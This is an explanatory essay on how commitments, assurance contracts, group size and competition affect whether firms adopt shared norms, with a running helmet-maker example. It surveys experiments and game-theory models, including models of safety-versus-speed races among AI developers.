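A helmet maker that promises to publish unconditionally has to publish alone if its competitor breaks its word. Promising to publish if the competitor does seems safer, but it may not settle whether anyone publishes. If both makers promise this, they can keep their word either by both publishing or by both withholding. And if one promises to do the same as the other while the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their word. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

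Their solution is to make each party's act depend on the other's commitment rather than on the other's act. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. The lawyers know each other's types, so both spouses do best to hire a flexible lawyer, and they settle peacefully.

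The two helmet makers could do the same with the help of a notary. Each may deposit a binding instruction, *m*: "Publish our results if the other maker has also deposited *m*. Otherwise, withhold them." Either maker may instead deposit nothing and choose for itself whether to publish or withhold. A response function *R* gives the two acts that follow from each pair of choices. *R*(*m*, *m*) is (publish, publish), while *R*(*m*, publish) is (withhold, publish) and *R*(*m*, withhold) is (withhold, withhold). Every pair of choices leads to exactly one pair of acts, which removes the circularity. The table shows what our maker earns.

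| Our maker's choice | Competitor deposits *m* | Competitor just publishes | Competitor just withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits *m* | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Just publishes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Just withholds | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Depositing *m* never earns less than either alternative, and it earns 3 instead of 1 or 0 if the competitor deposits it too. If both have deposited it, neither gains by doing anything else, so mutual publication is stable. The game is played only once and the companies may care about nothing but money. They need no norm and no goodwill, since the commitment changes the empirical expectation by itself: each maker can read in the other's instruction what the other will do. (It may seem unfair that *m* withholds from a competitor that just publishes. Kalai and colleagues let parties that make no commitment choose privately, so the instruction cannot respond to what they choose.)

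Mutual withholding is also stable, because a maker that deposits *m* alone still gets only 1. But it loses nothing by trying.

Kalai and colleagues prove, much more generally, that in any finite game between two parties, a suitable set of voluntary commitments can stabilise any feasible payoffs that give each party at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. They extend the result to more parties. They stress that it shows what is mathematically possible, and that the commitments may not be natural ones in real life. The method can also support harmful outcomes. For example, promises to match any competitor's price can lead shops to charge what a monopolist would.

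The method also depends heavily on the notary, who must be able to confirm that each instruction is genuine, that its author cannot withdraw it, and that its wording specifies an act whatever the other party deposits. Someone must then make sure that the makers publish their results, including the worst ones. The wording of the two instructions must also be compatible. If one maker's lawyers write "all crash tests" and the other's write "all impact tests", each maker may be counted as refusing under the other's instruction. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that ordinary contracts combined with informal talk are a natural version of the device. The parties talk until they agree on a text, and the contract takes effect only if both sign the same one.

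*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler procedure, designed for software agents. Each party announces what it would do, sees what the others have announced, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the announcements are binding. If anyone declines, all of them are free to act as they choose. This makes mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, and no party has to reveal its decision rule.

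Conditions can also matter when parties exchange information, such as crash-test results. Parties that can disclose what they know often do so unconditionally. But *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which an efficient outcome is possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

### Promises that bind once enough have signed

An *assurance contract* is a set of promises that take effect only if enough parties make them. A minimum-participation clause makes a treaty work the same way. The nine helmet makers could use an assurance contract to switch to the new crash test, and it would need only five of them, because the other four would then switch too.

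Suppose one maker signs this promise in January: "We will adopt the new test on 1 December if at least five makers have signed by 1 November. If not, this promise lapses." Four others sign between March and October. All five keep using the old test and earning 3 a month until December. They then switch on the same day, and the four makers that didn't sign gain by following. In the earlier example, where the makers switched one by one, the first lost 8.25 over four months. Here the first to sign loses nothing by being first, because it switches only when the others do. If too few makers sign, they all carry on as before.

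This removes most of the need for trust. A maker doesn't have to believe that four others will sign, because its promise can't hurt it if they don't. It must still believe that signatories will keep their word, but this is easy with the crash test, since none of the five gains by going back.

The makers still have to choose how many signatures the contract requires. Five signatories would have to rely on the other four makers to follow. Six would not, but requiring more signatures makes the contract more likely to fail. If each maker has an 80 per cent chance of signing, independently of the others, the contract has a 98 per cent chance of taking effect if it requires five signatures, 91 per cent if it requires six and only 13 per cent if it requires all nine.

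A public good poses a harder problem, because those who stay out can benefit from what the signatories do. In the game with four people and 20 tokens each, three people who contribute everything get 24 each, which is better than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. Two would get only 16 each. If the contract takes effect with three signatures, the fourth person can refuse to sign and get 44, rather than the 32 she would get by joining, so everyone would prefer to be the one who stays out. If the contract requires all four signatures, nobody can gain by staying out, because one refusal would leave everyone with 20. But one stubborn or confused person can then stop the other three. Whatever number of signatures is required, contributors would still gain by cheating, so someone has to enforce the contract.

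Signing can also hurt a helmet maker before the group switches, because the first to sign shows its customers that it doubts the test named on its current boxes. A trusted third party could keep the signatures secret until the fifth arrives, but makers then couldn't see the list growing, which might have encouraged them to sign.

### One number for everyone

Parties to an agreement must also decide how much each will do. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating this in an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. Groups of four played a public goods game with different budgets, from 80 to 200 units, and players earned between 0.4 and 0.8 units for each unit that anyone invested. They first decided whether to join the negotiations. Those who joined made proposals for three minutes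 and could then commit themselves. Finally, everyone invested.

In some groups, each participant promised only her own contribution, roughly as countries did in the Paris climate agreement. In others, participants had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate contribution for each, as the Kyoto negotiators had tried to do. The remaining groups negotiated a single minimum contribution for all participants, and the lowest number anyone proposed became binding. The table gives average contributions, including those of people who stayed out of the negotiations, as a percentage of the level that was best for the group.

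| What the group negotiated | Promised, with enforcement | Invested, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant's own contribution | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| A list of separate contributions | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The single minimum works because it makes every promise conditional on the others. A participant earns 0.4 from each unit anyone in the group invests, so she loses 0.6 if she invests one more unit on her own. But if hers is the lowest proposal in a group of four, raising it by one unit makes all four invest one more, and she gets back 1.6. If hers is not the lowest, raising it costs her nothing. She can therefore safely propose the level she would like everyone to meet. When all four took part, the minimum averaged 96 per cent of the best level.

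Only 43 per cent of the groups that negotiated a list agreed on one, although those that did reached 87 per cent of the best level. People who differ in their budgets and benefits have no obvious list to settle on. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four participants the same budget and benefits, investments reached 58 per cent with the list and 57 per cent with the single minimum, compared with 41 per cent with individual promises. A simple common rule therefore seems most useful to parties that differ, provided they can all accept it.

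A single minimum also gave people more reason to stay out and let others pay, but 82 per cent joined the negotiations when agreements were enforceable, about as many as with individual promises. Without enforcement, people kept many of their promises, though not all, whereas a purely self-interested participant would have invested nothing. Those who promised individual contributions offered much more without enforcement than with it, but invested less. Enforcement added 31 percentage points to investment under the single minimum, but only 11 under individual promises and 14 under lists, so it helped most when people had an ambitious agreement to enforce.

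These were groups of four strangers who, as *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* points out, bargained over a computer network without meeting. Bicchieri and Mercier report that promises are less credible when people communicate by computer, so the results might differ if the parties talked in person. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against assuming that the method would work as well in real negotiations, where the number of parties may matter. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, a single reluctant country among 192 could reduce the common minimum to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a "climate club" of a few large economies that agree on a minimum carbon price, then using border taxes and financial support to draw in other countries.

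## Is a switch easier in a small group?

A club of a few large economies seems more likely to agree on a carbon price than a group of 192 countries. The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for this view in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that a small group may provide itself with a shared good simply because its members want it, while a large group usually won't.

Suppose a shared crash-test laboratory costs 100 and brings the helmet makers 400 in total, whoever pays for it. If there are three equal makers, each gets 133, so any of them would rather build the laboratory alone than go without it. If there are nine, each gets only 44, so nobody will build it alone, although they would all gain by splitting the cost.

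Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member would pay for the whole good. Wikisum, an archive of anonymous class notes, gives his two other types. In an *intermediate* group, no member would pay for everything, but the others notice if one member stops contributing. In a *latent* group, the others don't notice. If one of nine makers stopped paying for the laboratory, the others' bills would rise from 11.1 to 12.5, and they would want to know why, but if one of 900 stopped, the bills would barely change.

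Being noticed matters for social norms too, since people can't reproach a member for conduct they can't see. Small groups also find it easier to talk. Five makers can meet around a table and form only 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225. Members of a small group are also likely to deal with one another again, so anyone who breaks a promise soon has to face the people she made it to.

However, a group can be privileged without being small. According to Wikisum, the political scientist Russell Hardin objected that Olson had conflated privileged groups with small ones because the two often coincide. If one of the nine helmet makers had half of all sales and got half of the benefit, it would gain 200 from the laboratory and might well build it alone. The other eight would then use it for free.

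### How many refusals can a group survive?

Olson's problem is that people want to enjoy a good without contributing to it. But a group may also fail to switch when nobody is tempted to cheat, because each member doubts that the others will switch. In that case, how much the group's size matters depends on how many members the switch requires.

| Chance that each member goes along | How many the group needs | Chance of success with 5 members | Chance of success with 50 members |
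|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | all | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | three in five | 0.99 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.5 | three in five | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If everyone has to agree, the group of fifty has almost no chance of switching. To do as well as the group of five, it would need members who were each about 99 per cent likely to agree. If three in five are enough, the larger group does slightly better, because a few refusals no longer prevent the switch and the share who agree is unlikely to fall far below 90 per cent. When members are less willing, the larger group is again less likely to switch, because a group of five may reach three by luck but a group of fifty will seldom reach thirty.

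These figures assume that members decide independently. If all fifty followed the advice of one trade association that was 90 per cent likely to recommend the switch, they would succeed with a probability of 0.9, however many were needed.

### The weakest link

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a well-known experiment on group size, using a game in which everyone depends on the least willing member. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times her own effort. After each round, the experimenters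 announced the lowest effort.

If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, and nobody could gain by choosing less. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. But a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

In all seven groups, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1. They seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, most of the students went back to 1.

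Pairs did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs that stayed together settled on 7. To see why, suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. With one partner, 7 is the better choice if she thinks he is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it. In a group of 15, she would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that each of the other 14 will choose it.

But when students in pairs changed partners every round, their choices drifted without a clear trend. Crawford suggests that students with a fixed partner chose partly to influence what that partner would do next, which makes little sense with someone you won't meet again. Some of the apparent advantage of small groups may therefore come from dealing with the same people repeatedly.

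"Small" also means very small in this game. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) pools the results of several experiments of this type. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
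| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

On these figures, nine helmet makers would already be a large group. But few norms depend entirely on the least willing member. In a related experiment that Crawford describes, students in groups of nine earned more when the group's median effort was higher and when their own effort was close to it. These groups settled at or near their first-round median instead of falling to the lowest effort, because one timid member could no longer spoil the result for everyone else.

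According to Weber, talking helps small groups in the weakest-link game, but large groups have difficulty coordinating even when their members can communicate.

### Starting with two

Real companies and communities do coordinate, even though they are much larger than laboratory groups. Weber thinks this may be because most of them began small. He tested the idea with groups of 12 students in nearly the same game, with every payoff 40 cents lower.

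Five groups had all 12 members from the start, and in each the lowest effort fell to 1. Nine other groups started with two players and added the other ten on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time. The newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every round before they joined. When these groups reached 12 members, the lowest effort was 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the remaining three.

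In three further groups, the newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. All three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Slow growth could keep a group at high effort only if the newcomers knew what the existing members were used to doing, and the existing members knew that the newcomers had this information.

The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few groups. If each group counts as one observation, a difference as large as that between the nine grown groups and the five that started with 12 members would arise by chance almost one time in ten. Growth can also reduce effort. In one group, the lowest effort had dropped by 1 when people joined, so members came to expect the drop and lowered their own effort in advance. In another experiment, Weber let participants acting as managers decide how fast to grow. All four managers expanded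 their groups too fast at first. Two started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

Two helmet makers could try something similar by running a joint testing scheme and admitting others once it had a good record. But Weber's pairs didn't interact with the other ten players until those players joined. The two makers would be competing with the other seven from the start, and if buyers wanted to compare all nine brands, a test that only two of them used would be of little value. Weber also points out that his results don't show how a group that is already large and stuck can recover.

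### When a few members can move together

A large group may contain small ones, such as a few friends or business partners, whose members can agree to switch together when none of them would dare to switch alone. Newton and Angus (2015), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, show that such agreements speed up the change when everyone deals with everyone else, but can also slow it in more complicated networks.

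In their model, each person gets 1 for every neighbour who shares the old practice with her, more than 1 for every neighbour who shares the new one, and nothing for a mismatch. People usually choose the practice that gives them the highest total given their neighbours' choices, but occasionally make a mistake. The 2013 working-paper version by Newton and Angus works through an example on a square grid, where each person has four neighbours.

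Suppose each match with a neighbour is worth 1.2 on the new practice and 1 on the old, and four people in a two-by-two block have adopted the new one by accident. Each has two neighbours inside the block and two outside, so she gets 2.4 if she stays with the new practice and 2 if she goes back alone. The block survives and may grow. But if two people side by side in the block can agree to go back together, each gets 3, because she matches the other as well as her two outside neighbours, and the block breaks up.

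If the new practice is worth 1.6, agreements between neighbours have the opposite effect. Two people beside the block can join it together and get 3.2 each instead of 3, so the new practice spreads without further accidents. If it is worth more than 2, any four people in a square can start the change themselves, since each gets more than the 4 she had before. For the helmet makers, the new test was worth 5 and the old one 3, a ratio of 1.67. On such a grid, joint moves would help the new test spread once a block of makers had adopted it, but four makers would not start using it on their own.

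Newton and Angus also simulated the process on real social networks, including the friendships among 34 members of a university karate club in the early 1970s. The table gives the average number of rounds before at least 95 per cent of the club had switched.

| Value of the new practice (old = 1) | People move one at a time | Up to four can move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 55,758 | more than 182,833 |
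| 1.6 | 14,846 | 15,008 |
| 2 | 4,740 | 469 |
| 3 | 1,683 | 152 |

Joint moves made the change at least three times slower when the new practice was only slightly better, and about ten times faster when it was twice as good. The number of rounds means little by itself, because a round could be a day or a year.

In the model, nine makers that all compare themselves with one another settle only when everyone uses the same practice, so a pair of members can't abandon a change that has settled halfway. An industry divided into regions or price ranges is more like the grid. Its early adopters are safest if some of them deal only with other adopters, and if those around this core have at least as many dealings with adopters closer to the core as with non-adopters.

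### Members who count for more

So far every member has had the same weight, which is rarely true of companies or countries. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe three stages in which a norm emerges, many states adopt it in a "norm cascade", and finally states take it for granted. They call a state *critical* if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. For example, a ban on a weapon gains much more when a major producer signs it than when a country that has never made or used the weapon does.

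Suppose one helmet maker has half of all sales and the other eight share the rest equally, and that a test's value now depends on the share of competitors' sales it covers rather than the number of competitors using it. If the large maker adopts the new test, it covers 53 per cent of the sales of each small maker's competitors. That is above the threshold of 3/8, so all eight follow. When the nine makers were equal, no single maker could have started the change.

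The large maker can also prevent the switch. If the other eight switched and the large maker never did, each of the eight would get 2.3, less than its 3 under the old test, so they have no reason to begin. If the large maker had 60 per cent of sales, the other eight would go back to the old test even after switching together.

A *holdout* of this kind, a member that refuses whatever the others do, is more likely to determine whether a small group switches. Among five makers, at least one must have a fifth of the market or more, while among fifty it is possible that none has more than 2 per cent. Even if a small group could switch quickly with all its members willing, the switch can therefore depend on one company's board of directors.

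But powerful holdouts do not always stop a norm from spreading. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) examines the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China opposed both campaigns, but both norms cascaded quickly anyway. Governments may have cared more about which side of the question they were on than about matching the largest armies. The holdouts still limited what the treaties could achieve, since a treaty does not remove the weapons of countries that don't join.

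### Who chooses the norm, and who stays outside?

A small group that can easily agree on a norm may choose one that suits only its own members. Suppose five of nine equal helmet makers design a test that favours their own products. If everyone used it, it would be worth 5 to each of the five but only 2 to each of the other four, who had 3 under the old test. The five switch together. Each of the others would then get 1.25 by following and 1.125 by staying, because most of its competitors have left the old test. So all four follow and end up with 2 each. They may appear to have accepted the new test willingly, though they would have preferred that nobody switch.

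Being able to see what the others do, talk easily and deal with each other repeatedly is equally useful to a few companies that want to keep prices high or test results secret. A small group may therefore be quick to adopt a norm that harms its customers and slow to give it up.

The group's members also have contacts outside it. In one version of Newton and Angus's model, the old practice is safe. It gives a person 1 for each contact, whatever that contact does, while the new one gives 4/3 if the contact also uses it and nothing otherwise. Suppose the members of a close-knit group all know one another, each also has one outside contact who keeps to the old practice, and up to eight people can switch together. In a group of three, the new practice gives each member 2.67 and the old one 3, so they give up the new one. In a group of five, the new practice gives each member 5.33 and the old one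 5, so they keep the new one. Groups of more than eight cannot switch all at once, so some members must first take up the new practice by accident. Joining them is worthwhile only if about three quarters of a member's contacts will then be using it. In a group of ten, one accident is enough for eight others to switch together, and undoing the change takes two. Groups of nine or ten therefore end up with the new practice in the long run. In a group of 18, starting the change takes seven accidents and undoing it only four, so groups of that size or more end up with the old practice.

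A group can therefore be too small to maintain a new practice among outsiders who follow the old one, or so large that the old practice prevails among its own members. The outsiders in this model only keep to their old habits. If they were competitors that could charge less by avoiding an expensive practice, five companies might also be too few.

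## What changes when the actors compete?

Bicchieri's account only describes what motivates a person. We can't use it alone to predict whether five helmet makers will keep paying for outside crash tests while a cheaper competitor skips them, which depends on what motivates a company.

### Can a company have a conditional preference?

A preference in Bicchieri's sense is only a disposition to choose, so a company can have one if its decisions follow a regular pattern. The preference is conditional if those decisions vary with what the company learns about other companies. Suppose a helmet maker's five directors would vote to publish its test results once 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 competitors, respectively, had published theirs. The company's threshold is four competitors if the majority decides and eight if the vote must be unanimous. Changing the voting rule can therefore change the company's threshold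 even if every director's preference stays the same.

The directors' thresholds partly reflect their convictions. A founder who thinks it wrong to hide test results may publish them whatever her competitors do, although the shareholders could replace her. But directors also depend on people who compare their company with others. An engineer may put up with secrecy while every maker is secretive, then leave when a competitor that publishes offers her a job. A retailer can drop the last two brands that withhold results, though it can hardly insist on results when no maker supplies them. An insurer, a regulator or a court deciding whether a maker took reasonable care will probably look at what other makers do. Managers also meet their competitors on standards committees and may want their approval. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation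 in AI development*, add journal publishers and grant-making agencies to the bodies that can indirectly enforce voluntary rules.

Norms can help explain what a company does even if it cares about all these people only because they affect its profits. Bicchieri's 2006 definition of a social norm covers people who follow a rule because others may punish them for breaking it. A company that publishes because its engineers would otherwise resign in disgust is therefore following a social norm. If it publishes because buyers want comparable figures, and nobody would blame it for stopping, it is following a convention. The motive matters most when nobody can see what the company does, since only directors with convictions are then likely to keep paying for expensive tests.

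Executives' motives are hard to infer from what they say. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and then derives the same conditional preference for two companies that care only about profit. The executives' answers are therefore compatible with both conscience and self-interest. Giving them also required little of either man, since the condition had not been met.

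### One race, four different games

A company faces a coordination problem if it would adopt a costly practice once it was sure its competitors had. If it would instead skip the practice to gain an advantage over them, it faces a dilemma.

The same race can be either, depending on how dangerous it is to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play two companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

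A winner could still lose everything through a "setback". The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser faced no such risk. The table shows a player's expected earnings at three levels of maximum risk if both players choose the same action in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
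| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Below a maximum risk of about 13 per cent, both players do better if both are always Unsafe. Between about 13 and 51.5 per cent, they face a dilemma, because both would do better if both were Safe, but each earns more from Unsafe whatever the other does. Between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, the game is a coordination problem, with one stable outcome where both are Safe and another where both are Unsafe. Above about 92.1 per cent, each player does better with Safe whatever the other does.

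Even in the coordination problem, how confident a player must be in her rival depends on the maximum risk. When that risk is 60 per cent, Safe is the better choice only if she is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will choose it too. When the risk is 90 per cent, she needs to be only 3 per cent sure.

These thresholds apply only if players must do the same thing in every round. When they can respond to each other, always choosing Safe is not stable at any of the three risks. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, she wins the prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also consider players who copy the rival's last move. Of the four strategies they compare, only starting with Safe and then copying is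 stable at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies are to choose Unsafe throughout, or to start with Unsafe and then copy.

### What people did in the race

The 340 people who completed the experiment played online for a few pounds. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

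When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This resembles the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and colleagues found in public goods games, although participants may have copied an Unsafe rival just to avoid losing the race. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought one ought to do, so the experiment provides no evidence about normative expectations.

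The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and barely so. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind did not make another Unsafe choice more likely, and the estimates lean towards it being less likely. The influence of the rival's last move is also less certain in the type of analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and do not establish what caused the choices.

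### When the leader slows down

In the experiment, an Unsafe player endangers only herself, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company can develop at any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. A disaster is possible only while the more capable company is ahead of safety research, and the risk may increase with the distance between them.

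A company's profits increase with its own capability at a rate *α* and decrease with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The companies could simply race forever. Fudenberg and Koh compare this with a strategy they call pacing:

1. If the companies are tied and level with safety research, both develop at speed *g* and face no risk.
2. If they are tied and somewhat ahead of safety research, both pause until it catches up.
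3. If one company is behind the other, it races until it draws level. This does not add to the danger, which depends only on the leader.
4. The leader slows to speed *g* if it is level with safety research, or pauses if it is ahead of it, provided that waiting for its rival is worthwhile. Sometimes it races a little further before it pauses.
5. If the leader is too far ahead of safety research, it keeps racing. A pause would have to be long, and the systems it had already built would remain dangerous in the meantime.

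Whether companies race or pace depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 40 per cent a year (*α*) and lowers its rival's by 30 per cent (*β*), that safety research advances at half the full speed (*g*), and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow by an extra 5 percentage points a year, or (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so both would rather race if the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent a year. But a company whose rival will race anyway loses 20 points of growth by slowing down, or (1 − *g*)*α*, so it will race too unless the risk is above 20 per cent.

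Between 5 and 20 per cent, both companies are better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 20 per cent, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which would be 2 and 8 per cent if the research advanced at four fifths of full speed.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range. One company is level with safety research and has a small lead over its rival. It slows down, and the rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the first company has lost its lead, and its expected earnings are 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do.

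With these numbers, the companies never face a prisoner's dilemma. Whenever both would do better by pacing, pacing is stable, because each sees immediately if the other speeds up and can respond. In one version, both pace until either stops, and then both race forever. Neither needs to care about the other or about what is right. But because they count only their own profits, they will race at a risk of 4 per cent a year even if everyone else would consider that reckless.

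The dilemma can return if companies can hide what they are developing. If a new system becomes visible only on release, some time after it is built, a company can race in secret and gain a lead before its rival reacts. In the example above, if companies discount future profits at 15 per cent a year and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent a year, pacing is stable if the delay between building and release is at most about three years and four months. If the risk is 6 per cent, the delay can be at most about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who reports on unreleased systems would shorten the delay, so companies may benefit from admitting one.

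Seeing a rival's actions sooner does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can only stop for good, where the risk ends once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where a company left racing alone would want to stop, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the news takes time to arrive, each would rather stop second, since the last to stop keeps a small lead. Each may also suspect that its rival will never stop, and if that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both could stop at once, but somewhat faster news can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. The news has to be much faster before stopping at once becomes stable again.

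### More competitors, less safety

Both of these models have two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when there are more. In its model, companies race to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first but makes a catastrophe more likely if it wins. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

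When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to build AGI even though each expects a net loss if it wins. Suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 200. Winning is then worth −20 on average, so all the companies would prefer that nobody succeeded. But a company that stays out while others race expects to lose 80. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects to lose only 68.

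UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains the policy implications. A company that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly may benefit, because its competitors then slow down too. A company may also call for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

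The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about who suffers and who can respond.

| Model | Whom a setback or disaster hurts | Can companies respond to one another? | What favours safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Only the winner | Yes, after each round | A high risk to the winner |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both companies | Yes, at once or after a delay | High risk, fast safety research, visible progress |
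| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All companies | No, unless one commits itself first | Few companies |

In the last model, companies choose only once, so they cannot reward a competitor for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. The model therefore underestimates how likely companies are to slow down in industries where they watch one another for years. The model of pacing may overestimate this likelihood in industries with many companies. With ten companies, one that sees a competitor speed up has to decide whether to start a race with all nine others.

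Experimental evidence on larger races is scarce. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the race game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not increase steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied between models. The models could often recall the rules while failing to keep track of the race or calculate its payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

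Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci examine when companies release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. If being first is a large advantage, companies release their systems too early. But each may wait to learn from its competitors' experience, and then too few enter the market. Companies deciding whether to adopt an unfamiliar safety practice might wait for the same reason, since the first to try it takes on the expense and risk of finding out whether it works.

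### Why agreements may stay small

If companies cannot rely on watching one another, they can sign an agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett explained why few may join. No world government can force countries to keep a treaty, so he asked which agreements would survive without outside enforcement. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

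Suppose each of the nine helmet makers can fund research that makes all helmets safer. Each unit of research is worth 1 to every maker, and funding *q* units costs a maker *q*²/2. A maker acting alone funds one unit. Members of an agreement choose what is best for them jointly, so each of *k* members funds *k* units.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
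|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8.5 | – |
| 2 | 9 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 40.5 | – | 64.5 |

An agreement among all nine makers would be by far the best for the group, but a maker that left it would get 64.5 instead of 40.5. The other eight would carry on with slightly less research. Makers would keep leaving for the same reason until only three remained, at which point none would gain by leaving. With these costs and benefits, an agreement can keep at most three members, whether there are nine makers or fifty.

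Barrett's general conclusion is that large agreements can be self-enforcing only when they achieve little more than the parties would have done anyway. When the parties have much to gain from cooperating, few will join.

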